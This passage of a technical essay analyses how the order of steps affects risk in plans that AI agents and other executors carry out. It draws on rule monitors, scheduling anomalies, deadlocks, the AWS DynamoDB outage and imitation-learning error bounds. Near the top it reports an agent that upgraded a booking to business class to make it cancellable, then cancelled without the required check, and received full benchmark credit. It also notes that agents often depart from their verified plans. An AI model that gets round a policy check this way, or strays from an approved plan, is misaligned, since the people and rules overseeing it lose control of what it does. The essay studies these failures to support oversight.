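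Most of the protection came from the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations on the airline tasks, and verifying the plans in advance reduced this only to 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, the number fell from 27 to 24. Adding the monitor eliminated all the violations. A verified plan can't prevent violations by an agent that doesn't follow it, and in experiments by Oota and colleagues, agents often departed from their own plans.

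The gain in completed work is less certain. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, SOTERIA succeeded on 50.8% and the best comparison method on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the file and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without enforcement and 18.6% with SOTERIA. Without enforcement, only 11.6% were free of violations, so SOTERIA still scored higher by that measure, but it was worse for a user who cared only about finishing. The paper's claim that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" is too strong for these tasks.

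### Missing rules and checks on the wrong thing

In one run without rule enforcement, a customer asked to cancel two bookings. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the final database was correct.

The rule above would have blocked both cancellations until the agent made the check, but it would not have stopped the upgrade. The airline's separate eligibility rule accepts business-class bookings, so if the agent upgraded the booking and then looked it up again, the booking would pass. Inserting one step before a check can therefore defeat the check even though it still comes before the cancellation. The approver would need another rule that either forbids upgrading a booking in order to cancel it or tests the class in which the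 customer originally booked.

A check can also be run on the wrong object. Suppose the executor computes the checksum of the original instead of the copy. The comparison always succeeds, and the deletion follows it, as the approver required. This check catches no bad copies, so the expected loss is €10,000, the same as for deleting first. Requiring matching identifiers stops an agent from checking one booking and cancelling another, but it doesn't help if the check and the deletion both name "the archive" and the check opens the wrong file. The airline rule addresses a version of this problem. The tool that looks for flown flights takes a list of flights, not a booking number, so the full rule also requires that the agent look up the booking first and that the flights it checks match those in the booking.

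He and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, which include skipped checks but not checks on the wrong object, so their results don't show how common this mistake is. An approver can test for it by giving the check a copy that is known to be bad. If the check accepts that copy, it provides no protection anywhere in the plan. Even when a check is on the right object, its result can go out of date before the executor acts on it.

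### Finding the step after a failure

Some systems apply rules only after a run has failed. AgentRx, which Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe in *AGENTRX*, derives rules from the tools' descriptions, any written policy and the run itself. It tests each step against these rules and gives the list of violations to a language model, which identifies the step where the run went wrong. This is too late to save an archive lost in that run, but an approver can use the findings to see which rule to add to protect the next archive.

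Barke and colleagues marked 170 failed runs by hand to find the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. A better agent might have recovered from the same state. On retail customer-service runs, AgentRx found the exact step 43% of the time, compared with 30% for a language model without the list of violations. On long web and file tasks, the figures were 36% and 33%, and AgentRx's answer was on average about 14 steps from the marked one. These AgentRx results are the best from several configurations. On runs from a system that investigates cloud-service incidents, the best configuration used a checklist of failure types and no violations, and it found the exact step 82.5% of the time, compared with 80.2%.

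The list of violations can also mislead. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a document and planned accordingly. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block much later in the run. The block was real, but the earlier mistake had caused it. Someone who wrote a new rule from this diagnosis would have put the rule in the wrong place.

### When backups make the order unimportant

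A reasonable objection is that companies keep backups, so a deletion in the wrong order shouldn't matter. With a backup, a check after the deletion regains some value, because the executor can again act on a bad result. Let *r* be the probability that restoring the backup works. Suppose that the company restores it only if the check reports a problem, and that by the time anyone notices a bad copy the check missed, the backup has expired. If restoring costs nothing, the expected loss from deleting first is

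€10,000 × (1 − 0.95r)

Checking first still loses €500, from the bad copies that the check misses.

| Probability that the backup works | Delete first | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €10,000 | €500 |
| 0.5 | €5,250 | €500 |
| 0.95 | €975 | €500 |
| 1 | €500 | €500 |

The objection is therefore correct for a free, perfect backup and nearly correct for a very good one. For thousands of replaceable files with tested backups, an approver could reasonably let the executor choose the order. But *r* is the probability for this particular loss. A backup made before the latest changes doesn't contain them, and one on the old storage is lost if the executor wipes it. A backup that nobody has restored may not work. In the archive example, a recycle bin keeps the files on the same disk, so moving them there doesn't free the space the executor wants quickly.

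A compensating action offsets an earlier action without restoring the earlier state. Returning a shipped item gets the money back, but the customer has still waited and may have paid for postage. The return counts as undoing the order only if the model leaves out those losses. A correction sent after a false notice doesn't make people forget the notice, and no later action makes a leaked document secret again.

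The cost of undoing a step can also depend on when it is undone. In the shopping example, undoing the order costs 3 before the item ships and 12 afterwards, so checking the delivery address just after ordering is still useful, though less useful than checking it before. The deadline for a check is when its result stops being useful, which may be later than the action.

The DAO's members got their ether back. According to the Commission's report, the fund's code prevented the attacker from moving the stolen ether for 27 days. During the delay and the few days after it, the people who ran Ethereum's software debated changing the blockchain's rules, and on 20 July 2016 a majority adopted a change that moved the fund's ether to an address where members could reclaim it. The contract itself could not have done this. A minority rejected the change and kept running the old version of the blockchain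 as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

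## Shared resources and timing

The attack on The DAO worked because another program ran in the middle of a plan. Most plans run alongside other programs, which wait for the same machines, spend from the same budget and write to the same records. The swap test is reliable only if nothing else changes the facts between steps, and it doesn't measure how long the plan takes. So an edit can pass the test and still delay someone else's work or stop it permanently.

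### Graham's nine tasks

List scheduling is a common way to share machines. Someone ranks the tasks in a priority list. As soon as a machine is free, it starts the first waiting task on the list whose prerequisites have all finished, and runs it without interruption. If no such task exists, the machine waits until one does.

Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied how badly this sensible rule can perform. Harvey Mudd College's lecture slides *Scheduling Anomalies* illustrate the problem with nine tasks on three machines. Task 1 lasts 3 units of time, tasks 2 to 4 last 2 each, tasks 5 to 8 last 4 each, and task 9 lasts 9. Task 9 can't start until task 1 has finished, and tasks 5 to 8 can't start until task 4 has finished.

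The machines start with tasks 1, 2 and 3, in list order. At time 2, tasks 2 and 3 finish, so one machine starts task 4 and another is idle. At time 3, task 1 finishes and task 9 starts. At time 4, task 4 finishes, and the two machines not running task 9 work through tasks 5 to 8. All the tasks are finished at time 12. No schedule can be shorter, because tasks 1 and 9 must run one after the other and together take 12 units.

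The table compares this schedule with two others that differ only in the priority list. Each entry gives a task and when it runs.

| Priority list | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 (0–3), 9 (3–12) | 2 (0–2), 4 (2–4), 5 (4–8), 7 (8–12) | 3 (0–2), 6 (4–8), 8 (8–12) | 12 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3, 9, 7, 8 | 1 (0–3), 3 (3–5), 9 (5–14) | 2 (0–2), 5 (2–6), 7 (6–10) | 4 (0–2), 6 (2–6), 8 (6–10) | 14 |
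| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 (0–3), 6 (3–7), 9 (7–16) | 2 (0–2), 3 (2–4), 7 (4–8) | 4 (0–2), 5 (2–6), 8 (6–10) | 16 |

The last list swaps only tasks 3 and 4, which are next to each other in the list and don't depend on each other. Starting task 4 earlier delays task 9, even though it looks like an improvement because four other tasks depend on task 4. Those four tasks become ready before task 9 does, and they occupy the machines when task 9 could have started.

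Changes that ought to help can cause the same problem:

| Change to the original schedule | Task 9 starts at | End |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 |
| Add a fourth machine | 6 | 15 |
| Shorten every task by one unit | 5 | 13 |
| Let tasks 7 and 8 start without waiting for task 4 | 7 | 16 |

The last row qualifies Bäckström's remark that removing constraints is harmless for scheduling. The old 12-unit timetable is still possible, but a scheduler that always starts the first ready task won't follow it. *Scheduling Anomalies* (Hsu, 2011) points out that with four machines, a smarter scheduler could leave one idle for one unit so that it is free for task 9. To do that, the scheduler must know about task 9 in advance. If it learns of each task only when the task becomes ready, it may have to be greedy.

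### A limit on the delay

Graham proved that these delays have a limit. With *m* identical machines, changing the priority list can lengthen the schedule by a factor of at most

2 − 1/m

Let T be the length of the schedule under the old list and T′ its length under the new one. In time T, the machines can do at most *m* × T units of work, so the tasks contain no more work than that. The rest of the machines' time under the new list is idle time. A machine is idle only when no task is ready, which means that every task still to start is waiting for one that is running. Graham used this to find a chain of tasks, each dependent on the one before, with the property that some task in the chain is running whenever any machine is idle. The tasks in a chain have to run one at a time under any list, so together they last at most T. While one of them runs, at most *m* − 1 machines are idle, and the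 total idle time is at most (*m* − 1) × T. Adding work and idle time gives

m × T′ ≤ m × T + (m − 1) × T

and dividing by *m* gives the bound. The argument doesn't depend on how anyone found the old schedule. The survey *Scheduling on Two Types of Resources* (2019) therefore states the result as a guarantee that list scheduling never takes more than 2 − 1/m times as long as the best possible schedule.

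For the nine tasks, the factor is 5/3, so no priority list can produce a schedule longer than 20 units. Graham's theorem also holds when tasks are shorter or there are fewer constraints. A version for a changed number of machines gives a limit of 18 units with four machines.

Swapping two neighbouring tasks on the list can be enough to delay the finish by the largest possible factor. Suppose two machines share a list of three independent tasks that last 1, 2 and 1 units, in that order. One machine does both short tasks while the other does the long one, and everything ends at time 2. If the last two tasks are swapped, both short tasks run first and the long one ends at time 3. The schedule takes 3/2 times as long, the largest possible increase for two machines.

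The bound also applies only to the end of the whole schedule. With the list that takes 14 units, task 3 ends at time 5 instead of time 2, which is 2.5 times as late. If task 3 belongs to another department, a guarantee about when the last task ends doesn't help that department.

Garey and Graham (1975), in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, showed that if the tasks also compete for one further resource, such as memory, the worst factor rises from 2 − 1/m to *m*. With an unlimited number of machines, the factor has no limit. To illustrate their example with made-up numbers, suppose ten machines have ten one-hour jobs that each use a tenth of the network, and each job must be preceded by a one-minute setup that needs the whole network. If the setups come first on the list, they take ten minutes, all ten jobs then run together, and everything ends after 70 minutes.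 If the jobs come first, each job starts as soon as its own setup ends and blocks the next setup for an hour, so the same work takes 610 minutes.

### How a deadline turns a delay into a failure

Suppose the nine tasks take hours instead of units, and the company rents the machines under a contract that ends after 15 hours, when the provider wipes them. The original list finishes with three hours to spare, and the list that takes 14 hours finishes with one hour to spare. After the swap of tasks 3 and 4, the provider wipes the machines when task 9 has run for eight of its nine hours. The swap adds only four hours to the schedule, but the company loses the whole result of task 9.

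If the deadline were 20 hours or later, an approver could accept any priority list, because Graham's bound guarantees that every list would meet it. For an earlier deadline, the approver has to work out the new schedule. Assuming that each task takes its longest possible time isn't safe, because tasks that finish early can make the whole schedule longer. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with processors of different speeds. A simulation in which every task takes its longest time finishes at 18 units, but a run in which some tasks finish sooner ends at 20.5. Even a simulation that treats all processors of each kind as the slowest of that kind finishes at only 20.

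*Dependency Graph Approach for Multiprocessor Real-Time Synchronization* (2018) lists three responses to these anomalies. The scheduler can keep to a fixed timetable even when tasks finish early, which wastes machine time. It can use the spare time in a way that avoids the anomalies, which takes extra computation during the run. Or the planner can allow for the worst case from the start, which for the nine tasks means reserving 20 hours for work that usually takes 12.

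Zhu and colleagues fix some of the task order and processor assignments in advance, and prove that a task finishing early can then never delay the end. On artificial sets of tasks, this lowered the worst-case time by an average of 5–25%, depending on the test setting. The average time rose by 4.2% across all the systems tested, but fell by 1.2% on those that had shown anomalies. When a plan has a hard deadline, a slightly slower average is worth accepting for a finishing time that one simulation can establish.

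Hsu describes this kind of failure on NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which landed on 4 July 1997 and began missing deadlines a few days into its mission. A low-priority weather task held a lock, a marker that only one program can hold at a time, and a high-priority task had to wait for it. Medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from running and releasing the lock. Each missed deadline caused a total system reset and data loss. A standard remedy is to lend a lock's holder the priority of the most urgent task waiting for the lock, so that medium-priority tasks can't interrupt.

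### Two processes and two locks

Two programs that need the same two locks can wait for each other forever, unless both take the locks in the same order. Suppose the executor and a nightly backup program each need to lock both the catalogue and the new storage, and both lock the catalogue first. If they start at the same moment, one gets the catalogue and the other waits without holding anything, so the first can finish and release both locks.

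Now suppose the executor swaps its two requests and locks the storage first.

| Moment | Executor | Backup program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | locks the storage | |
| 2 | | locks the catalogue |
| 3 | asks for the catalogue and waits | |
| 4 | | asks for the storage and waits |

Each program holds the lock that the other needs, and neither will release its lock before finishing. This is a deadlock, and it lasts until something outside the two programs intervenes. The swap passes the test for harmless reorderings because taking one lock neither depends on nor changes the state of the other. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) pointed out that deadlock can arise even when no task needs more resources than the system has. Here, either program could finish if it ran alone.

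A trial run would almost certainly miss the deadlock. Suppose each program runs once an hour at unrelated times and takes 10 milliseconds to get from its first lock to its second. They deadlock only if they start within 10 milliseconds of each other. The chance of that is 1 in 180,000 each hour, so it happens about once in 20 years. A company with a thousand such pairs of programs would have a deadlock about once a week.

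Gordon College's *Deadlock* lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

- Only one process, or running program, can use each resource at a time.
- A process can hold one resource while it waits for another.
- Nobody can take a resource away from the process that holds it.
- There is a circle of processes, each waiting for something that the next one holds.

The usual way to prevent deadlock is to number all the locks and require every process to take them in increasing order. A process then only ever waits for a lock with a higher number than any it already holds. If processes formed a circle, each waiting for a lock held by the next, the number of the lock being waited for would rise at every step, and after a full turn it would have to be higher than itself. That is impossible, so no circle can form.

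If the catalogue is lock 1 and the storage is lock 2, the executor's edit breaks the rule. An approver can see this from the plan and the numbering, without predicting when the backup will run. The approver can also use the rule to identify harmless edits, such as swapping the two steps that release the locks. That swap can't cause a deadlock, because releasing a lock never involves waiting.

Under this rule, a process that holds lock 2 and then discovers that it needs lock 1 has to release lock 2 and start again. Taking lock 1 in advance avoids this, but keeps others waiting for a lock the process may never use. The proof also fails if even one program ignores the numbering. A scheduler can instead refuse to grant a free lock when granting it could lead to a deadlock. The Banker's Algorithm does this by granting a request only if every process could still finish in some order. But it has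 to know in advance how much each process might need, and a University of Virginia course reading says its author knows of no modern software that uses it. According to the same reading, fixed rules are far more common in practice, and operating systems that can't rely on them tend to detect the deadlock, kill a process and restart it. This works poorly for a plan with irreversible steps. If the executor has already deleted the original archive, a restarted plan fails at the copying step.

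### Checks that go out of date

Locks prevent other programs from changing something between a check and the step that relies on it. Without a lock, a check can fail to protect that step even when it comes first. Suppose two executors share a budget with €1,000 left, and both check it before either buys anything. Each correctly finds enough for its own €600 purchase, and together they overspend by €200. Moving the budget check an hour earlier in one plan gives the other executor an extra hour to spend the money between that check and the purchase.

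The improved archive plan has the same problem, because updating the catalogue and notifying users first puts two more steps between the check and the deletion. If other programs have a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of damaging the copy, each hour of delay adds about €100 to the expected loss on an archive worth €1 million. That is small compared with the €500 expected loss from bad copies that the check misses, so the new order is still sensible if the two steps are quick. If the catalogue update waits a week for approval, the delay adds about €16,800 to the expected loss.

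### The AWS outage of October 2025

An out-of-date check started one of the largest recent failures of an online service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and its database service, DynamoDB, underlies many of its other products. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how automatic programs kept these addresses up to date in its Northern Virginia region. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan that listed which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each Enactor worked as follows:

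1. Pick up the latest plan.
2. Check that it is newer than the plan last applied.
3. Write it to each of the service's endpoints (the named addresses that customers connect to) in turn, retrying where necessary.
4. Delete plans that are much older than the one it has just applied.

The check in step 2 ran only once, before the first write. The remaining steps normally took little time, so the check's result stayed correct. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor experienced unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints. The table shows what happened to the main regional endpoint, using made-up plan numbers.

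| Event | Plan at the main endpoint |
|---|---|
| Slow Enactor confirms that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | 99 |
| Slow Enactor retries other endpoints while the Planner produces many newer plans | 99 |
| Fast Enactor applies plan 150 to every endpoint | 150 |
| Fast Enactor starts deleting plans much older than 150 | 150 |
| Slow Enactor reaches the main endpoint and writes plan 100 | 100 |
| Fast Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 100 | none |

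Deleting the plan removed every address for the endpoint, so new connections to DynamoDB failed. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

Nobody had changed the text of any plan or the order of any Enactor's steps. If the slow Enactor had reached the main endpoint before the fast one, plan 150 would have replaced plan 100 and nothing would have gone wrong. Each write was a transaction, meaning that it took effect completely or not at all, so two Enactors could not leave an endpoint with a mixture of two plans. However, the check on the plan's age was outside the transaction.

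The empty record lasted less than three hours, but its consequences lasted much longer. All times are Pacific.

| Service affected | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 pm | 2:40 am | 2 h 52 min |
| Launching new virtual servers (EC2) | 11:48 pm | 1:50 pm | 14 h 2 min |
| Network load balancers, which spread traffic over servers | 5:30 am | 2:09 pm | 8 h 39 min |
| Whole event | 11:48 pm | 2:20 pm | 14 h 32 min |

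Some database clusters in another service, Redshift, were not available again until 4:05 am on 21 October. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* says some customers reported trouble for up to 15 hours. The technical explanation comes only from AWS, though it is detailed and unflattering to the company. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the fault before turning them on again.

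The load balancers also had a timing problem. New servers went into service before their network settings had reached them, so health checks failed on working machines. The system removed those machines, then restored them when the next check passed.

### Keeping a check current, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to repeat the check just before acting. If the slow Enactor had compared plan ages again before each write, it would probably have detected that plan 100 was out of date. The comparison has to come after any waiting, and even then another program can act in the brief gap before the write. Repeating the check is quick when it compares two numbers, but for the archive it takes another hour. A repeated check can also raise false alarms. Once the catalogue points to the copy, users may edit files there, and the copy will no longer match the old checksum even though nothing is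 wrong.

With version numbers, a storage system can detect a change to a record without repeating the full check. The system raises the record's number at every change, and an executor that wants to write has to supply the number it saw when it checked. If the number has changed since then, the system refuses the write. The executor gets a visible error instead of a silent failure, but it has to repeat its work. Suppose ten executors read the same record, each spend an hour preparing a change, and all submit at once. Only one succeeds, and the other nine have to start again. If this repeats until all ten have written, they spend a total of 55 hours on work that would have taken 10 hours if they had taken turns.

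Comparing the number and writing the record must be a single atomic operation, so that no other program can act between the two parts. In the outage, an atomic operation that replaced a plan only with a newer one would have blocked plan 100. One that deleted a plan only if no endpoint was using it would have left outdated addresses in place, which is probably much better than having no addresses. However, atomic operations make other programs wait, so the Enactors' transactions could delay one another. Atomic operations also usually work only within one system. The archive's copy and original are on different storage, so no ordinary command can check one and delete the other in a single operation.

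A reservation keeps others from changing a resource between the check and the action. For the archive, the executor could make the copy read-only before checking it and lift the restriction after deleting the original. The check's result then stays valid unless the disk fails, but nobody can edit the archive in the meantime. For the shared budget, the executor could set aside €600 before it starts. This may block someone else's purchase even if the executor never spends the money.

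If an executor crashes while holding a reservation, others could wait forever, so many systems use leases, which are reservations that expire unless the holder renews them. But a lease also expires if the holder can't renew it, as happened during the outage. AWS needs an active lease on each physical server before it can start new virtual servers there, and renewing a lease depended on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired across the region. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, so many servers needed new leases at once that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers began limiting incoming requests and restarting machines at 4:14 am, and all the leases were in place again by 5:28 am.

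A lease can also expire while its holder is merely slow, and the holder may then act on a reservation it no longer has. If the executor's lease on the archive copy expires before the deletion, the executor has to stop and check the copy again, even if the deletion is the only step left.

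## Processes that magnify or correct small differences

In the AWS outage, an unusual delay in one program led to more than 14 hours of disruption. Most delays in automatic systems do no such harm, because a later step waits, tries again or overwrites the bad value. A small difference, whether from an edit or from chance, grows or disappears depending on what the later steps do with it.

### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

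A process has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two runs that start almost identically move apart exponentially. The difference between them grows by about the same factor at each step until it is as large as the process allows. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast this happens. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the standard formula:

difference after t steps ≈ starting difference × e^(λt)

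Small differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. A process is chaotic in the technical sense if it is deterministic, stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle and has a positive λ.

The logistic map is a one-line example. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into

x′ = r × x × (1 − x)

and then repeats the calculation with the result. At r = 4, one can see the growth exactly by writing x as sin²θ. The next value is then 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so every step doubles the angle. A small difference between two angles doubles too. The difference in x therefore doubles on average, and λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

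A difference of one millionth needs about 20 doublings to reach the size of the whole range from 0 to 1, because 2²⁰ is about 1,050,000. Repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x) doubles small differences on average at each step. Two runs that start at 0.300000 and 0.300001 reach 0.0434 and 0.0430 after 10 steps, 0.177 and 0.151 after 15, and 0.942 and 0.033 after 20. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would delay this separation by only about ten steps.

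The same formula removes differences when r = 2.5. Sequences starting anywhere between 0 and 1 approach 0.6, and near 0.6 a difference halves at each step, so λ is −ln 2.

Many errors in plans grow more slowly than errors in a chaotic process. A robot that sets off 1° off course and never corrects its heading is 1.7 cm from its intended line after 1 m and 1.7 m from it after 100 m. The error grows in proportion to distance, so λ is zero, but 1.7 m is still enough for the robot to hit a wall.

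### Gradual growth and thresholds

A small difference that crosses a threshold sends the process down a different branch in one step, without having to grow first. For example, an executor that deletes old backups whenever a disk is more than 90% full will delete them at 90.01% but not at 89.99%.

A second simple rule behaves differently from the logistic map. Numbers below 0.5 move halfway to 0, and all other numbers move halfway to 1. The difference between two numbers halves at every step if they start on the same side of 0.5, but they separate at once if they start on opposite sides. In the table, every pair starts one millionth apart.

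| Step | Logistic map, r = 4 | Threshold rule, same side | Threshold rule, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0000016 | 0.0000005 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.00000003 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 |
| 15 | 0.026 | about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 | about 10⁻¹² | 1.00 |

On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a roughly straight rising line with slope λ, while a threshold appears as a flat or falling line with a sudden jump.

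Gradual growth and thresholds also respond differently to a smaller starting difference. In the logistic map, a difference ten times smaller reaches any given size about three steps later. With a threshold, a difference ten times smaller makes a split about ten times less likely if the starting values are evenly spread, but a split that does happen is just as large. More precise measurements therefore delay the effects of gradual growth, while the way to guard against a threshold is to stay well away from it, for instance by freeing some space before the disk gets close to 90%.

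### What one mistake costs if the executor can recover

An executor uses feedback if it observes the result of each step and adjusts the next one. If a robot that has drifted 10 cm from its planned path halves the remaining error at each step, it is less than 1 mm from the path after seven steps.

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, gives exact limits on how much mistakes can worsen the outcome. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) assume that each step of a task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. They define *u* as the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over for the rest of the task.

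Suppose an executor takes a wrong action at step 10 of a 100-step task. If *u* is 3, the mistake adds at most 3 to the total loss. If nothing can bring the task back on course, each of the 90 remaining steps can add 1, for up to 90 in later loss. The same mistake at step 95 could affect only the last five steps. An early edit is therefore riskier than a late one if the executor can't recover, but if it can, the position matters much less.

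Two bounds extend this to a program that makes mistakes at random. Let T be the number of steps, ε the average share of steps at which the learner departs from the expert, and J the expected total cost:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

In the first bound, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, ε is measured in the situations the expert gets into. In the second, it is measured in the situations the learner gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 10 under the first bound and 0.3 under the second.

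The T² arises because ε is an average and the mistakes may all come early. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards. If that mistake spoils the whole task, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the bound.

The proof of the second bound compares a run in which the learner takes the first *t* actions and the expert takes the rest with a run in which the learner takes one more action. The two runs differ only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step, and the disagreement adds at most *u* to the expected loss. Adding up the T comparisons gives uTε. In effect, *u* is the constant K that was hard to find for the archive plan, because the expected loss is at most *u* times the expected number of wrong actions.

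This works only if *u* covers every wrong action in every situation the learner can reach, so one irreversible action can make it useless. The learner must also know what to do after a mistake, which perfect demonstrations don't show. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the situations that arise, and the learner trains again with those answers added.

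### Does a longer task need much better accuracy?

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared growth to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes, and shows that in the worst case, querying the expert can't improve on copying. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) reaches a similar result for tasks without recovery, where an error rate κ in a single state can produce a loss on the order of κT². To keep the loss proportional to the task's length T, a learner would have to halve its error rate whenever the task doubled in length.

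Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the loss from plain copying can grow in proportion to the task length rather than its square. They use a recoverability parameter, μ, which is the largest drop in expected future reward that a single departure from the expert can cause. Like *u*, it is small when the expert can repair the damage. Earlier bounds gave DAgger a loss proportional to μ times the task length for a given number of demonstrations. The result for plain copying holds even without easy recovery, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner can represent the expert's behaviour, applies one shared rule at every step, and trains with the logarithmic loss. This loss heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, the squared growth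 returns.

This result concerns how much training a learner needs, while the T²ε bound takes the learner's error rate as given. Better training makes mistakes rarer but doesn't reduce the harm any particular mistake does. An executor that almost never errs can still lose 90 steps if it errs at step 10.

### When feedback makes an error worse

Feedback helps only if the correction is about the right size. If the robot 10 cm off its line moves back by two and a half times its error, it ends up 15 cm away on the other side. The next correction leaves it 22.5 cm away, and after seven corrections it is 1.7 m from the line.

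Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learned controller can magnify small errors even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. The controller is trained on an expert's demonstrations, without information about how the system responds to its actions. In the proof, two different systems fit the demonstrations, and the expert behaviour that stabilises one would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would copy the expert poorly. A smooth, deterministic controller that copies the expert well must therefore destabilise one of the two, and its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. When actions come from a fixed list, such as chess moves or words, earlier results show that the error grows no faster than a power of the task's length.

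In a simulation of one such system, applying no control produced larger errors at first than the learned controllers did, but those errors didn't build up, and it eventually outperformed all of them. The learned controllers that committed to four or eight actions before observing the system again did better than those that chose one action at a time. The system was designed to be difficult, and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary copying works well when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But an approver can't assume that an executor will correct an error just because it observes every step. A better test is to start the executor slightly off course and see whether it returns.

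### Repeated runs of coding agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A small difference early in an agent's run can therefore affect everything it writes and does later. Three studies of this effect examined differences caused by chance, the wording of the task or the model's internal state. None of them changed a step in an approved plan, so they show how agents respond to small differences in general but not what a particular edit will do.

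Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated runs that differed only by chance. They gave 500 software-repair tasks to three models, each in two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, and at zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token. They ran each arrangement ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

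Within an arrangement, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread in any of the six pairs of model and scaffold. One reason is that a server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing, and rounding can then change the scores slightly.

Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 at normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the texts were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and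 solved the task. The two runs also differed in many later choices, so this pair can't show that the 94th token caused the failure.

The outcomes varied much less than the texts. The table gives the estimated results of five attempts per task for two arrangements.

| Arrangement | All five succeed | Mixed results | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
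| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

In both arrangements, most tasks had the same result every time, even though the runs almost always took different paths. Some tasks are probably so easy that any reasonable path works, and others so hard that none does. Chance matters in the tasks with mixed results, which made up more than a third of the total for DeepSWE-preview. Bjarnason and colleagues expect the effect to be larger on longer tasks, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by varying task length.

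### Changing the wording of a task

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) altered 1,530 questions in mathematics and general knowledge to produce about 11,150 new versions, then counted how often an agent's answer to a new version differed from its answer to the original. Some versions paraphrased the question or replaced words with synonyms, which Zhang and Guo call "meaning-bearing" rewrites. Others changed only the presentation, by reordering sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence.

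Zhang and Guo matched rewordings and presentation changes for size and found that rewording altered the answer 19.69 percentage points more often. The difference had the same direction in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method. The researchers intended both kinds of change to preserve the meaning and the correct answer, so the result can't show how agents react when the task itself changes.

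The size of the gap is uncertain. It was only 1.08 points when a new model was tested on the group of tasks where Zhang and Guo had predicted a clear gap. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and another judged whether they preserved the question, so some paraphrases may have accidentally changed the question, which would exaggerate the gap. When a second judge model rechecked 1,486 of the judgements, its chance-corrected agreement with the first judge was 0.50 out of 1.

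Rewording an instruction usually left the agent's first action unchanged but affected its later reasoning. It reduced similarity to the original reasoning more than presentation changes did, by 5.6 points at the second step, 9.3 at the third and 8.8 at the fourth. An approver who checked only that the first action was the same would miss this. The gap stopped growing after the third step, whereas a difference that multiplied at every step would be expected to keep growing.

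### Near-ties between tokens

Suppose the two best candidates for the next token score 10.00 and 9.99. A disturbance that changes the gap by 0.02 can reverse the choice, but the same disturbance would not reverse it if the scores were 10 and 5.

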